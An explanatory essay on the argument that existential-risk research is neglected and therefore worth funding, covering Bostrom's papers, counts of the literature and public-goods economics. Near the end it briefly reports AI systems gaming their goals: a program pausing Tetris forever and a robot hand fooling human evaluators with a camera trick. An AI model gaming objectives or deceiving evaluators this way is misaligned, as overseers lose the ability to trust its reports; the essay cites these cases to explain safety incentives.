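# The neglect of existential-risk research as an argument for funding it

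## The argument as Bostrom made it in 2002 and 2013

The neglect argument for funding existential-risk research is roughly that some dangers could end or permanently cripple civilisation and very few people study them, so a donor's next dollar does unusual good in this field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known line in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he wrote that there was more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. He also wrote that markets may provide too little protection against these risks. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, later turned the idea into a general criterion called neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem already receives. The criterion helped steer philanthropy towards AI safety, which is work to prevent severe harm from advanced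 AI systems.

### The terms

Bostrom grades a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity. Its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, moderate global warming or a deep worldwide recession falls outside the definition, because humanity could recover. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan is also excluded, because it might be terminal for the cities under attack but not for the species. The definition does include outcomes that kill nobody, such as a permanent end to technological development. The wider term global catastrophic risk covers any risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover.

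Economists call something a public good if its provider cannot keep anyone from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Deflecting an asteroid is a clear example, because it would protect people in countries that paid nothing towards it, and protecting one more person would cost nothing extra. A company would struggle to charge for this service, so the market may supply too little of it. Much of the benefit would also go to people not yet born, which makes it a transgenerational public good.

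Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar or hour of work, as opposed to the average over everything spent so far. Suppose a telescope survey spends $10 million and finds 80 of 100 dangerous asteroids, then spends another $10 million and finds 15 more. On average, it has found 4.75 asteroids per million dollars. But a donor who offers a third $10 million can fund the discovery of at most the 5 that remain, or 0.5 per million, which is the figure that matters for the donor's decision. The drop from 8 per million to 1.5 and then to at most 0.5 shows diminishing returns, where each further dollar achieves less than the one before. This often happens because people do the easiest and most promising work first.

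Let B(R) be the good that total resources R achieve. The average value is B(R)/R, the marginal value is the slope B′(R), and returns diminish wherever that slope falls as R grows. According to the neglect argument, existential-risk research has a high marginal value because its R is close to 0, where the curve is steepest.

### What the 2002 paper says, and where

The remark about markets comes in section 2, where Bostrom gives four reasons why existential risks need different handling from familiar disasters. Humanity cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that ends it. Existing institutions and attitudes developed in response to other kinds of danger. Reductions in existential risk are global public goods, so the market may undersupply them. And counting future generations multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how much one discounts future benefits. After the remark about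 public goods, Bostrom discusses international action and the limits of national sovereignty, and he draws no conclusion there about research budgets.

Directly after the list, Bostrom says it is surprising, given the importance of the subject, how little systematic work exists on it. He tentatively offers three partial explanations: many of the gravest risks stem from anticipated technologies that people had only recently begun to understand, the subject is unavoidably interdisciplinary and speculative, and people may be averse to thinking seriously about a depressing topic. He does not mention the economics of public goods here. In 2002, then, he applied his remark about markets to protection against the risks, and explained the shortage of research separately, on partly academic and partly psychological grounds. The full neglect argument connects the remark about markets to the shortage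 of research.

Bostrom begins his policy recommendations, in section 9.1, by calling for more research, both detailed studies of particular risks and general work on the ethics, methods and policy they involve. He concedes that researchers always find that their own field needs more research, but insists that this time it is true. He supports this with the dung-fly sentence, but gives no count or citation and doesn't explain nearby what would qualify as a work on existential risks. As evidence, the sentence amounts to an informed person's impression of the literature, expressed as a joke.

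In Section 9.2, Bostrom returns to public goods and proposes an international framework through which all people could share the cost of reducing the risks. In Section 9.5, he writes that some of the lesser existential risks "can be countered fairly cheaply", and suggests more funding for organisations that map near-Earth objects, such as NASA's asteroid-tracking programme and the Space Guard Foundation. He also recommends a public watchdog for hazardous physics experiments and more spending on defences against pandemics. In Section 9.6, he argues that work on existential risk gives donors less of a "feel-good dividend", because the goal is abstract and the risks are not yet causing suffering. He therefore wants society to give people more credit for devoting time and money to global safety, relative to other philanthropy.

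In none of these passages does Bostrom connect neglect to the value of additional funding. He bases the asteroid recommendation on its low cost. He does think it would probably be cost-effective to shift a larger fraction of defence budgets towards the pandemic measures, but even with existential risks left out of account, because the measures would help contain ordinary epidemics.

The link does appear once, in a footnote. At the end of section 9.4, on the order in which societies should develop technologies, Bostrom mentions peace and international cooperation as worthy goals. But he adds in note 22 that resources are limited, so it is crucial to prioritise. He argues that a million dollars could "make a vast difference to the amount of research done on existential risks", while the same sum spent on world peace would have a negligible effect. He is comparing what extra money would do in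 a nearly empty field with what it would do in a crowded one, which is most of what effective altruists later meant by neglectedness.

The claim is also limited. In the footnote, Bostrom measures the effect of the million dollars by the amount of research it would produce, and in a field with hardly any research, a million dollars is bound to multiply the output. He does not consider there how much the extra research would lower the risk, or estimate how much good a million dollars for peace would do. Even a tiny addition to peace spending could be worth more than a large increase in research papers if the papers changed nothing.

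### Other writers on neglect and spending, 1996 to 2008

Bostrom was not the first to complain of inattention. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, whose book *The end of the world* appeared in 1996. The publisher's description of the book attacks politicians, "and indeed philosophers", for ignoring manifest dangers to future generations. In the press that year, Leslie himself emphasised the size of the danger. In *The end is nigh*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, Leslie (1996) recounts that he first put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent and then raised it to 40 per cent. He raised it because of the doomsday argument, which treats humanity's apparently early place in its own history as evidence that the history will be short. The astronomer Martin Rees also wrote mainly about the odds, and in *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilisation no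 better than an even chance of lasting to 2100.

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, came closer to a claim about spending in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The book examines asteroid impacts, a runaway chain reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) writes that Posner argues all four warrant more thought and response than they receive, and that cost-benefit analysis can usefully assess them. In *Public policy towards catastrophe*, Posner (2008) also argues that policymakers give too little attention to disasters of very low or unknown probability and enormous loss.

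Cost-benefit analysis is a different way to decide what to fund. It compares the cost of a measure with the harm it is expected to prevent, and past spending matters only to the extent that it changes either one. The analysis can therefore justify spending on a risk that already receives a lot of money, and rule out spending on a neglected risk that no affordable measure would reduce.

Jason Matheny, a health economist, searched EconLit, an index of economics publications, and the Social Sciences Citation Index, and found "virtually nothing" on the cost effectiveness of reducing extinction risks. He reports this in the introduction to his 2007 *Risk Analysis* article, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*; the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces the introduction on its profile page *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*. His finding is narrower than the dung-fly remark, and better because he names the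 databases and the question. It covers only economic evaluation, so there could still be a large scientific literature on any single hazard.

Matheny's guesses about the cause of the neglect also differ from Bostrom's. People may think extinction is impossible or inevitable, and in either case beyond human control. They may think it inconsequential compared with the social issues to which economists usually apply cost-effectiveness analysis. Or the methodological and philosophical problems may seem impossible to solve. Several of these would be good reasons to withhold money if they were correct, but Matheny presents them only as how things may seem to people. His case for spending is that extinction may be very improbable and yet so grave that preventing it could be cost effective, and he works through the prevention of asteroid impacts as an example.

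### The 2013 paper

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013, *Global Policy*) restates the case, starting with the stakes. Bostrom argues that many theories of value imply that even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value (value weighted by the probability of obtaining it), yet the issues "remain poorly understood". This time he quantifies the comparison of literatures, using the publication database Scopus.

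Bostrom also writes more directly about money in the paper's policy implications, where he suggests that funding analysis of a wide range of existential risks, and of possible ways to mitigate them, may be the most cost-effective way to reduce such risks today. The 2002 footnote was about the amount of research, whereas this suggestion is about reducing risk, which is presumably what a donor wants. The "may" is Bostrom's own, and he gives no calculation to support the suggestion.

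The comparison also changed. In the footnote, Bostrom compares research on existential risk with world peace, while in 2013 he compares it with other ways of reducing existential risk, such as asteroid surveys or stockpiles. A reader could accept the later claim and still think that a charitable dollar is best spent on something else, such as malaria prevention. Bostrom relies on the size of the stakes to rule that out.

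### The argument in full

Neither paper sets the argument out step by step. Assembled from both, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Little research on existential risks exists.
2. The scarcity has causes unrelated to the worth of the subject.
3. Early money achieves more than later money, so the next dollar does more in a field this small than in a crowded one.
4. The stakes are very large.
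5. Therefore donors should fund research on existential risks.

The argument needs a premise about the stakes because neglect alone is no reason to fund a subject. Many little-studied subjects deserve no more study than they get. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion, and added that even a probability of about 1 per cent would merit very serious attention because so much is at stake. This premise may justify the funding without any appeal to neglect. If the smallest reduction in risk is worth more than any ordinary good, a donor should pay for it as readily in a crowded field as in an empty one, provided no better way of reducing risk is available. Neglect then matters only for choosing among ways of reducing risk. It matters much more to donors who think the stakes are large but not overwhelming,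 because they still have to weigh this cause against others.

The claim about early money bases advice about the next grant on a fact about the past. It also assumes that research lowers risk, which happens only if somebody acts on the findings or the findings redirect other spending. A donor could see strongly diminishing returns in papers and still have little idea how much the money improves safety.

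Unless we know why research on existential risk is scarce, its scarcity could count against the subject as easily as for it. Scholars may have considered the subject, judged that they could learn nothing useful, and turned to other work. Some of Bostrom's explanations answer this worry better than others. A distaste for gloomy topics would keep researchers away whether or not the questions were worth studying. The subject's speculative nature is a weaker answer, since it may deter researchers by making progress difficult. The undersupply of public goods supports the argument better, because it predicts too little research even where everyone would gain from more.

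How scarce the research is depends on when one looks and what one counts. The scarcity is at least less severe than it was. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, describes the risks as the subject of a growing body of research. Even in 2002, Bostrom declined in section 9.5 to discuss how to reduce the risk of nuclear war because "a vast literature" on it already existed, yet nuclear holocaust is second on his list of the ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct. His comparison with research on the dung fly holds only if that literature is excluded.

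## Counting the research on human extinction

The first premise of the neglect argument is that little research on existential risks exists. In August 2012, for a paper published in 2013, Bostrom searched Scopus for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". He plotted the results in a bar chart titled "Academic prioritisation". The chart has no printed values, but its bars show about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction, a ratio of more than 18 to 1.

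Others repeated the comparison. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, wrote that there were more academic papers on dung beetles than on the fate of *Homo sapiens*, and the journalist Kelsey Piper quoted him in an article for Vox. Aaron Gertler read the article and checked the comparison, because he distrusts claims about the world that rest on numbers of search results. He published his findings on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019). On 4 February 2019, he searched Google Scholar for work published since 2018 and got 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction", a ratio of about 4 to 1. When he also included results for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", the second count rose to 940 and the ratio fell to about 2 to 1.

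Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods repeated the Scopus search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. But they also found 7,166 papers when they searched for "genocide". They report the results in *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, which criticises the way Bostrom and his successors think about extinction.

| Search by | Database and date | Dung beetles | Terms for the risk | Results for the risk | Ratio |
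|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Scopus, August 2012 | about 900 | "human extinction" | under 50 | over 18 |
| Gertler | Google Scholar, February 2019, work since 2018 | 1,830 | "human extinction" | 449 | 4.1 |
| Gertler | the same | 1,830 | also "existential risk", "global catastrophic risk" | 940 | 1.9 |
| Gertler | the same | 1,830 | also asteroid detection, supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 | 1.6 |
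| Gertler | the same, without bare citations | 1,080 | as in the row above | about 1,180 | 0.9 |
| Schuster and Woods | Scopus, March 2020 | 2,103 | "human extinction" | 100 | 21 |

### How far the ratio depends on the search

Gertler's four rows come from one database on one day, yet the ratio of beetle results to risk results falls from 4.1 to 0.9. Most of the drop comes from adding search terms. The rest comes from excluding works that Google Scholar found only in the reference lists of other works. This removed 750 beetle results but almost none for his longest list of risk terms, leaving more results for risks to humanity than for beetles.

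He checked the result by reading a sample of the papers behind each number. The beetle papers were all about dung beetles, but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with risks to humanity. After excluding those, he judged that there were still more papers on dung beetles. He had also tried some looser search terms but dropped them because they too returned irrelevant papers. "Catastrophic risk" without "global" returned nearly as many papers as the dung beetle search, but insurers use the phrase for hurricanes and droughts. "Mass extinction" returned more than twice as many as the dung beetle search, but nearly all of them were about natural history.

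The choice of database matters at least as much, although the figures do not isolate its effect. Scopus normally searches titles, abstracts and keywords. Google Scholar also searches full texts, so a paper that mentions human extinction only once can count. Gertler's search covered only about thirteen months of recent publications, which favours a young field, whereas the Scopus totals go back decades. He adds that Google Scholar gave him results similar to Bostrom's for 2012, but he does not report them. If they were similar, the gap on Google Scholar narrowed between 2012 and 2019.

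The gap between the number of papers on dung beetles and the number on human extinction in Scopus did not narrow between August 2012 and March 2020. Papers on human extinction at least doubled, from under 50 to 100, while papers on dung beetles rose from about 900 to 2,103, a factor of 2.3. That is about 160 more dung beetle papers a year, against roughly 7 on human extinction. These rates are rough because the 2012 figures come from a chart and Scopus also adds older papers to its database. Still, they don't suggest that the phrase "human extinction" was catching up.

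Schuster and Woods then ran their searches in JSTOR, a database of mainly humanities and social science publications, and got very different results. "Human extinction" returned 66,809 results, more than the 43,926 for "genocide", while "extinction" alone returned 134,089. If the search had looked for the exact phrase, half of all the JSTOR documents that mention extinction would have to contain the words "human extinction". In Scopus the same share is 100 out of 138,280, or fewer than one in a thousand. More likely, the JSTOR search accepted any document with "human" and "extinction" somewhere in its text, which would include a lot of ecology and anthropology. "Existential risk", which has fewer unrelated uses, returned only a little over 100 results in either database. The 66,809 results are therefore poor evidence of a huge literature on human extinction.

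### What a keyword search misses

Any keyword search makes two kinds of error. It returns works that are not about the subject, and it overlooks works that are. Information scientists call the share of results that are relevant the search's precision, and the share of all relevant works that the search finds its recall. Suppose a search returns *H* results with precision *p* and recall *r*, and *N* relevant works exist. The relevant results number *Hp*, and they also number *Nr*, so

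*N* = *Hp* / *r*.

For dung beetles, both *p* (the share of results that are relevant) and *r* (the share of the relevant literature that the search finds) are close to 1, because papers that use the phrase are about the insect and almost everyone who studies the insect uses the phrase. The number of results is therefore a fair estimate of the size of the literature. For human extinction, *p* and *r* could be far apart. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 of the 100 papers in Scopus are relevant but make up only 5 per cent of the relevant literature. Then *N*, the size of that literature, is 100 × 0.8 / 0.05, or 1,600, and the ratio of dung beetle papers to human extinction papers falls from 21 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. If *r* were 2 per cent, *N* would be 4,000, and there would be more papers on human extinction than on dung beetles.

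Nobody can estimate *r* without first deciding which works are relevant. A simulation of the climate after a nuclear war is relevant to whether humanity would survive one, even if it never uses the word "extinction". In a note to the sentence about academic attention, Bostrom writes that scholarly treatments of existential risk as such, "or even of human-extinction risk", are rare, and cites four: his own 2002 paper, Leslie's book, Matheny's article and a 2009 work by Wells. He adds that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks, or on specific questions relevant to many of them. The chart illustrates only the first statement. A reader who sees it without the note could easily conclude that scholars had ignored nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change as well.

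Schuster and Woods also report evidence of a huge amount of research on specific dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and genetically engineered bioweapons, and they blame the small numbers on Bostrom's "own selective terms and criteria". Their main example is genocide, which Bostrom classes as a local risk because it destroys one people but leaves humanity alive. They reply that the perpetrators of genocide want to remove some ways of being human for good, which on their reading fits the part of his definition about permanently curtailing humanity's potential. If they are right, the total should include the 7,166 papers on genocide, which is more than three times the number of beetle papers.

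Few people who use Bostrom's definition of existential risk will count genocide as one, since humanity has survived every genocide so far. The number of papers on genocide is still a useful comparison. In the same database, genocide has 72 times as many papers as human extinction and more than three times as many as dung beetles. Academics do study mass death, at least where it has already happened, though Bostrom's comparison of human extinction with dung beetles, a television series and a chemical compound might suggest that they prefer trivia. The genocide figure also weakens one of the explanations Bostrom offered in 2002, that people are averse to thinking seriously about a depressing subject.

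A lot of relevant work never appears as an academic paper. Bostrom cites a study that Robert Oppenheimer ordered before the first nuclear test in 1945, on whether the explosion could set off a chain of nuclear reactions in the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks the resulting report may be the first quantitative risk assessment of human extinction. A search of journals for "human extinction" would miss it, because it is a numbered Los Alamos report titled *Ignition of the atmosphere with nuclear bombs*. The Stern Review of 2006, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1 per cent a year to set its discount rate, the rate at which it reduced the weight of future benefits. Over a century that compounds to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The extinction figure is one input to a long report on another subject. Classified work on weapons and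 biological defence is even harder to count. Gertler guesses that people outside academic science, including governments, spend far more time and money on human extinction than on dung beetles.

### Bibliographies that people have screened

A better method is to have people read the results. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) describes a bibliography made this way, The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge hosts it. In the first ten months, 51 participants screened 10,001 abstracts to judge whether each publication belonged. The team then trained a neural network on these judgements to predict which new publications would be relevant, and participants check its predictions. The bibliography has been updated monthly since June 2019.

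TERRA's inclusion criteria are wider than Bostrom's. CSER calls a risk catastrophic if it causes roughly 10 million deaths or more, and existential if it causes human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, whether or not the collapse is permanent. A publication can qualify without containing the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", so TERRA can include a climate simulation that Bostrom's search would miss.

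The network estimates the probability that each new publication is relevant, and the team sets the threshold for including it. A lower threshold catches more relevant works but also more irrelevant ones. CSER's *Key concepts* explains that the team built three versions of the model, designed to catch 50, 75 and 95 per cent of the publications that participants would judge relevant. CSER's *All publications*, which uses the highest setting, includes irrelevant works such as a 1992 paper on the survival of frozen human egg cells and a 2023 paper on making hydrogen from biomass. The 95 per cent figure applies only to publications that people have screened. Keywords determine which publications reach screening, so relevant works that the keywords miss do not lower the figure. A summary in the 2024 reprint, Shackelford (2024), recommends using such tools alongside hand-compiled bibliographies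 for now.

Participants screened 10,001 abstracts, many of them irrelevant, so that figure is not comparable to the 2,103 papers on dung beetles. Shackelford and colleagues do claim that an "overwhelming volume of relevant research" already exists, even though the study of existential risk has only recently become an integrated field. Their claim is compatible with Bostrom's chart from six years earlier, although the chart suggests nearly the opposite about much the same dangers. The chart covers works that name human extinction, while the Cambridge team wanted everything useful for assessing or reducing the risks.

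Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count of research that describes itself as concerning global catastrophic or existential risk, in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue similar in scope to Scopus, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts. They found 3,437 documents, about thirty times the number that Schuster and Woods found for "existential risk" in 2020. Much of the difference must come from searching full texts and including "global catastrophic risk".

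They then grouped the documents using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many documents in the set cite it, so that a few famous works don't make unrelated documents look similar. They discarded documents with fewer than two shared references and groups of five or fewer documents, then read the titles and abstracts in each remaining group. They dropped eight groups as irrelevant, including work that uses "existential risk" to mean the danger an illness poses to a patient, and later dropped three more that held very few relevant documents. They kept 1,105 documents in ten groups for the review, on subjects such as AI, climate change, pandemics and food security.

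About 32 per cent of the original results remained. This share is only a rough measure of precision, because some documents were excluded for lack of shared references, including a few that turned out to be important, while some irrelevant ones were kept. But it gives an idea of how much a raw count can exaggerate. If the same share applied to Gertler's 940 results, about 300 would remain, and the ratio of beetle results to extinction results would rise from 2 to 1 back to 6 to 1.

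Jehn and colleagues also found about 10 documents a year around 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, an average growth of about 23 per cent a year, or a doubling every three years and four months. These totals include some false hits, but the TERRA data, in which people have checked each item, show the same trend. By 2023 the field was producing roughly as many documents a year as Scopus had been adding on dung beetles between 2012 and 2020. The databases differ and the OpenAlex search was more inclusive, so this doesn't show that the field has caught up, but it does make the old ratio of 18 or 21 to 1 a poor description of the field in the 2020s.

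Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that their review leaves out most research on some of the dangers themselves. They write that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the literature that uses the two terms. Nuclear war does not form its own group in their data, although scholars have studied it since 1945. They think this is because the research began long before anyone spoke of global catastrophic risk and has kept its own vocabulary. They cite Boyd and Wilson's study of the United Nations digital library, in which nuclear war accounts for 69 per cent of all mentions of existential hazards. Research on asteroids and ecosystem collapse is also mostly missing, as is most of climate scientists' work on extreme warming.

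AI, by contrast, is the focus of about a quarter of the documents each year, more than any other danger, with climate change a close second. Concern about AI developed in the same two decades as the two terms, often among the same people, so those who write about it are more likely to use them. AI's share therefore partly reflects word choice. It is also a share of catastrophic-risk research, so measuring how much of all AI research concerns safety would require a count of all AI papers. Even within AI safety, a useful technical paper on making a system follow its instructions may contain neither term.

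Inconsistent definitions also make the research hard to count. In *Extinction of the human species*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition", and Jehn and colleagues found that authors use "existential risk" for anything from the end of humanity to the decline of an industry. They recommend calling the field the study of global catastrophic risk, partly to make the work easier to find. If researchers follow this advice, future counts will rise for "global catastrophic risk" and fall for "existential risk", even if the amount of research stays the same.

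### How much research there is, and what another paper is worth

The counts support the fairly narrow claim that, up to 2020, very few academic papers took human extinction as an explicit subject, and few works compared existential risks with each other or treated them as a class. This holds in Scopus at both dates, and Gertler interprets his own results the same way. The claim does not extend to individual dangers. There was a large literature on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change throughout, while Jehn and colleagues call ecosystem collapse surprisingly under-researched from the standpoint of global catastrophe. A donor who wants to fund work on a particular danger needs the count for that danger, not the count for "human extinction".

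Suppose the narrow claim is right and a field has only 100 papers. The neglect argument depends on how much good the 101st would do, and the count contains no information about that. One reason is that papers are a field's output, whereas neglectedness concerns the resources that go in. Imagine one field spends $1 million and publishes 100 papers, and another spends $10 million and publishes 50. Judged by papers, the second field looks more neglected, although it has ten times the money. Its work may be harder, in which case the low count is a sign that the next dollar will buy less research there.

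Gertler suspects that human extinction is hard to start studying. A student interested in dung beetles can buy traps, follow a professor into a national park and start collecting, but one interested in human extinction will find few classes, reliable methods or published lists of open questions. Gertler thinks the field could be vast and still be hard for most people to contribute to. He responded by starting to collect lists of open questions, which makes sense if the field lacks ways in and not only money. Comparing the number of papers on dung beetles and human extinction doesn't show whether the field lacks only money or also ways in.

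A total also treats all papers alike. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of AI, is the most cited of the works that Jehn and colleagues single out as prominent in the field, but it adds no more to the total than an article that mentions existential risk in passing. In two of the ten groups, a small circle of authors wrote most of the documents, so the number of papers there overstates how many people have thought independently about the problem. The total could also rise steeply without progress on the most important questions. Bostrom warned in 2013 that if money for existential-risk research became available, too much of it might go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines can study with familiar methods, at the expense of dangers such as machine superintelligence or engineered organisms.

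The number of documents could also fall while useful work increased. Jehn and colleagues found a clear dip in the count in 2020, though scientific publishing as a whole did not dip that year. Only the group of documents on pandemics grew. They suggest that researchers turned from other risks to COVID-19, some by writing about it and others by working on it outside academia, where their work would not appear in OpenAlex.

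## Why markets and states undersupply protection for future generations

Protection against existential risks is a transgenerational public good, which may explain why research on human extinction is scarce, whatever the subject's worth. A small model shows how much protection is lost because other countries share the benefits and how much is lost because future people do.

### A model of the shortfall

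Suppose *n* equal countries face the same risk, and let *G* be the total they spend on reducing it. Each country gains *a*·ln(*G*), where *a* is a sum of money that reflects how much the country values safety. The logarithm represents diminishing returns, since every doubling of *G* adds the same benefit. Each country pays only its own share of the cost.

A country acting alone will add a dollar as long as that dollar brings its own people more than a dollar's worth of safety. Each country's benefit from combined spending *G* is *a*·ln(*G*), so the next dollar is worth *a*/*G* to it. That value falls to one dollar when *G* = *a*, so the countries stop at a combined total of *a*, however they split the bill. If one country pays all of it, the others are just as safe and pay nothing, which economists call free riding.

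A world government acting for everyone alive would count the gains of all *n* countries. The next dollar would be worth *n*·*a*/*G*, so it would spend until *G* = *n*·*a*. Counting the benefits to future people raises the best level of spending further. If living people receive a share *s* of all the benefits, the total benefit across generations is *n*·*a*·ln(*G*)/*s*, and the best level of spending is *n*·*a*/*s*.

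With 20 countries, and with living people receiving 1 per cent of the benefits, the model gives these levels:

| Who decides | Whose benefits count | Total spending | Share of the optimum across generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country separately | Its own living people | *a* | 0.05% |
| A world government | Everyone alive | 20*a* | 1% |
| An impartial planner | Everyone, living and future | 2,000*a* | 100% |

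When each country decides separately how much to spend, it stops at the point where one more dollar would bring $1 of benefit to that country, $20 to everyone alive and $2,000 to all generations together.

The model starts with countries because governments can tax their residents. Private buyers would buy far less protection. In a country of 50 million identical people, each person receives one fifty-millionth of the country's gain, so if *a* were $10 billion, people buying protection separately would spend a total of $200.

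A world government would correct only part of the undersupply. Raising spending from *a* to 20*a* would cost 19*a* and bring living people benefits of about 60*a*, so they should welcome it. Raising it further to 2,000*a* would cost another 1,980*a* but bring them only about 92*a* more. Voters who cared only about themselves and their contemporaries would reject the second increase, however well countries cooperated.

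The model also implies that donations can displace public spending. If a philanthropist pays for some protection, each state has less reason to pay, and together the states cut their spending by the amount of the gift. The total stays at *a* until donations have replaced all the public money. A gift may therefore add nothing even when there is a shortfall, unless governments were spending nothing to begin with.

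### The missing trade with future people

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom describes the intergenerational part of the problem as a trade that cannot happen. Future people would gladly pay the living for a safer world, since their existence may depend on it. But they cannot make the offer or send the money, whereas two neighbouring countries can negotiate over a shared river.

Public debt is the nearest thing to a trade in which future people pay for their own protection. A government can borrow to build vaccine factories and leave later taxpayers to repay the loan, so the people who make the decision pay less for safety. But lenders want their money back within decades, so borrowing cannot make people who will live a thousand years from now contribute.

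### Why research falls short too

Knowledge about a risk is also a public good, so research can be underfunded for a second reason. A bunker that stays habitable for years after a nuclear war protects only the people inside it, so any country that wants one has good reason to build it. But if one country paid for the research behind the design, every country could use it, and the country that paid would struggle to charge the others. Both problems apply to asteroid deflection and pandemic prevention. States want too little protection, so they have little use for findings about how to provide it, and they capture only part of the value of the findings they do pay for.

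In a podcast interview, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, says he thinks states and philanthropists are often right to subsidise research because the people who do it do not capture all its effects (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*). But this applies to all basic science. Knowledge about dung beetles is also a public good, and nobody expects future generations to pay for it. The economics of knowledge therefore cannot by itself explain why dung beetles attracted more papers than human extinction. The difference depends on how universities and funders divide the money they already give to science, where academic habits and psychology may matter more.

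Cotton-Barratt also gives one reason why people create too much risk in the first place. A researcher who makes a flu virus more transmissible could cause an accident that kills five people or 500 million. The second accident is 100 million times worse for the world, but not for the researcher, who has only one career and one life to lose. This is called the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't take more from people than they have. He suggests requiring such researchers to buy liability insurance, since an insurer has more to lose and would demand stricter precautions. But he thinks insurers might cover only tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, while a very bad pandemic could cost trillions.

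### Where one state, or one company, has reason enough

The model adds up what every country spends, which suits a problem like climate change, where total emissions matter. Other kinds of protection don't depend on the total. *Why cooperate?*, by the economist Scott Barrett, separates goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states from "single best efforts", which one state or a few can supply, and "weakest links", which depend on the states that contribute least. It treats agreements about what states ought not to do as a separate problem.

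Asteroid defence is the usual example of a single best effort. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an article in the magazine Resources, describes a scenario in which an asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity unless somebody diverts it. The article argues that the money would appear because the incentive to act is so strong. Detection is similar, since one rich country can run the telescopes and everyone can use the warning. However, a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, published under the same title, notes that even these goods tend to be undersupplied without coordination, because leaders would rather another capable country paid.

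The exception is also weaker when the danger is uncertain. Suppose diverting the asteroid costs $20 billion and is worth $1 trillion to each of 20 countries. If the impact is certain, any one of them would rather pay the full cost than go undefended. If the chance of impact is 1 in 100, the defence is worth only $10 billion to each country, so none will pay for it alone, even though it is worth $200 billion to them together. Most existential risks look more like the uncertain case.

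Weakest-link problems are harder still. If one careless laboratory can start a pandemic, a country that makes its own laboratories perfectly safe is still exposed to everyone else's. Paying for safer laboratories abroad might solve this.

AI developers are a different sort of exception, because they gain privately from some safety work. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* mentions a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a robot hand that used a camera trick to convince human evaluators that it was completing its task. Customers don't want products that behave like this, so developers have a commercial reason to fix them. They have much less reason to guard against a catastrophe that would mostly harm strangers, or to delay a release while competitors go ahead.

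Shulman and Thornley add that the companies most likely to deploy a dangerous system are those that most underestimate the danger, so the average company's caution provides limited reassurance. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, told Gilson (2026) about a similar trap. Each laboratory can reason that the race will continue whether or not it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it should stay in. Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, could pay for safety research.

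### What living people would pay for themselves

In the model, nearly all the value of protection goes to future people. But Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on protection even if it ignores future people and counts only American lives, using the rules its agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent risk of one from engineered pandemics and a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the total is about 17 per cent per century, or 1.85 per cent per decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a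 catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their package of countermeasures would cost about $320 billion over the decade, which they round up to $400 billion. It includes $176 billion for the Biden administration's biodefence plans, $122 billion for a network that would watch waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and about the same for nuclear risk. They assume that the whole package would lower the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

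- A catastrophe would kill at least 5 in 9 people, so a cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes the test even if nobody counts the benefits to future generations or foreigners. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for most of these inputs. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and each life is valued at $11.8 million with a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

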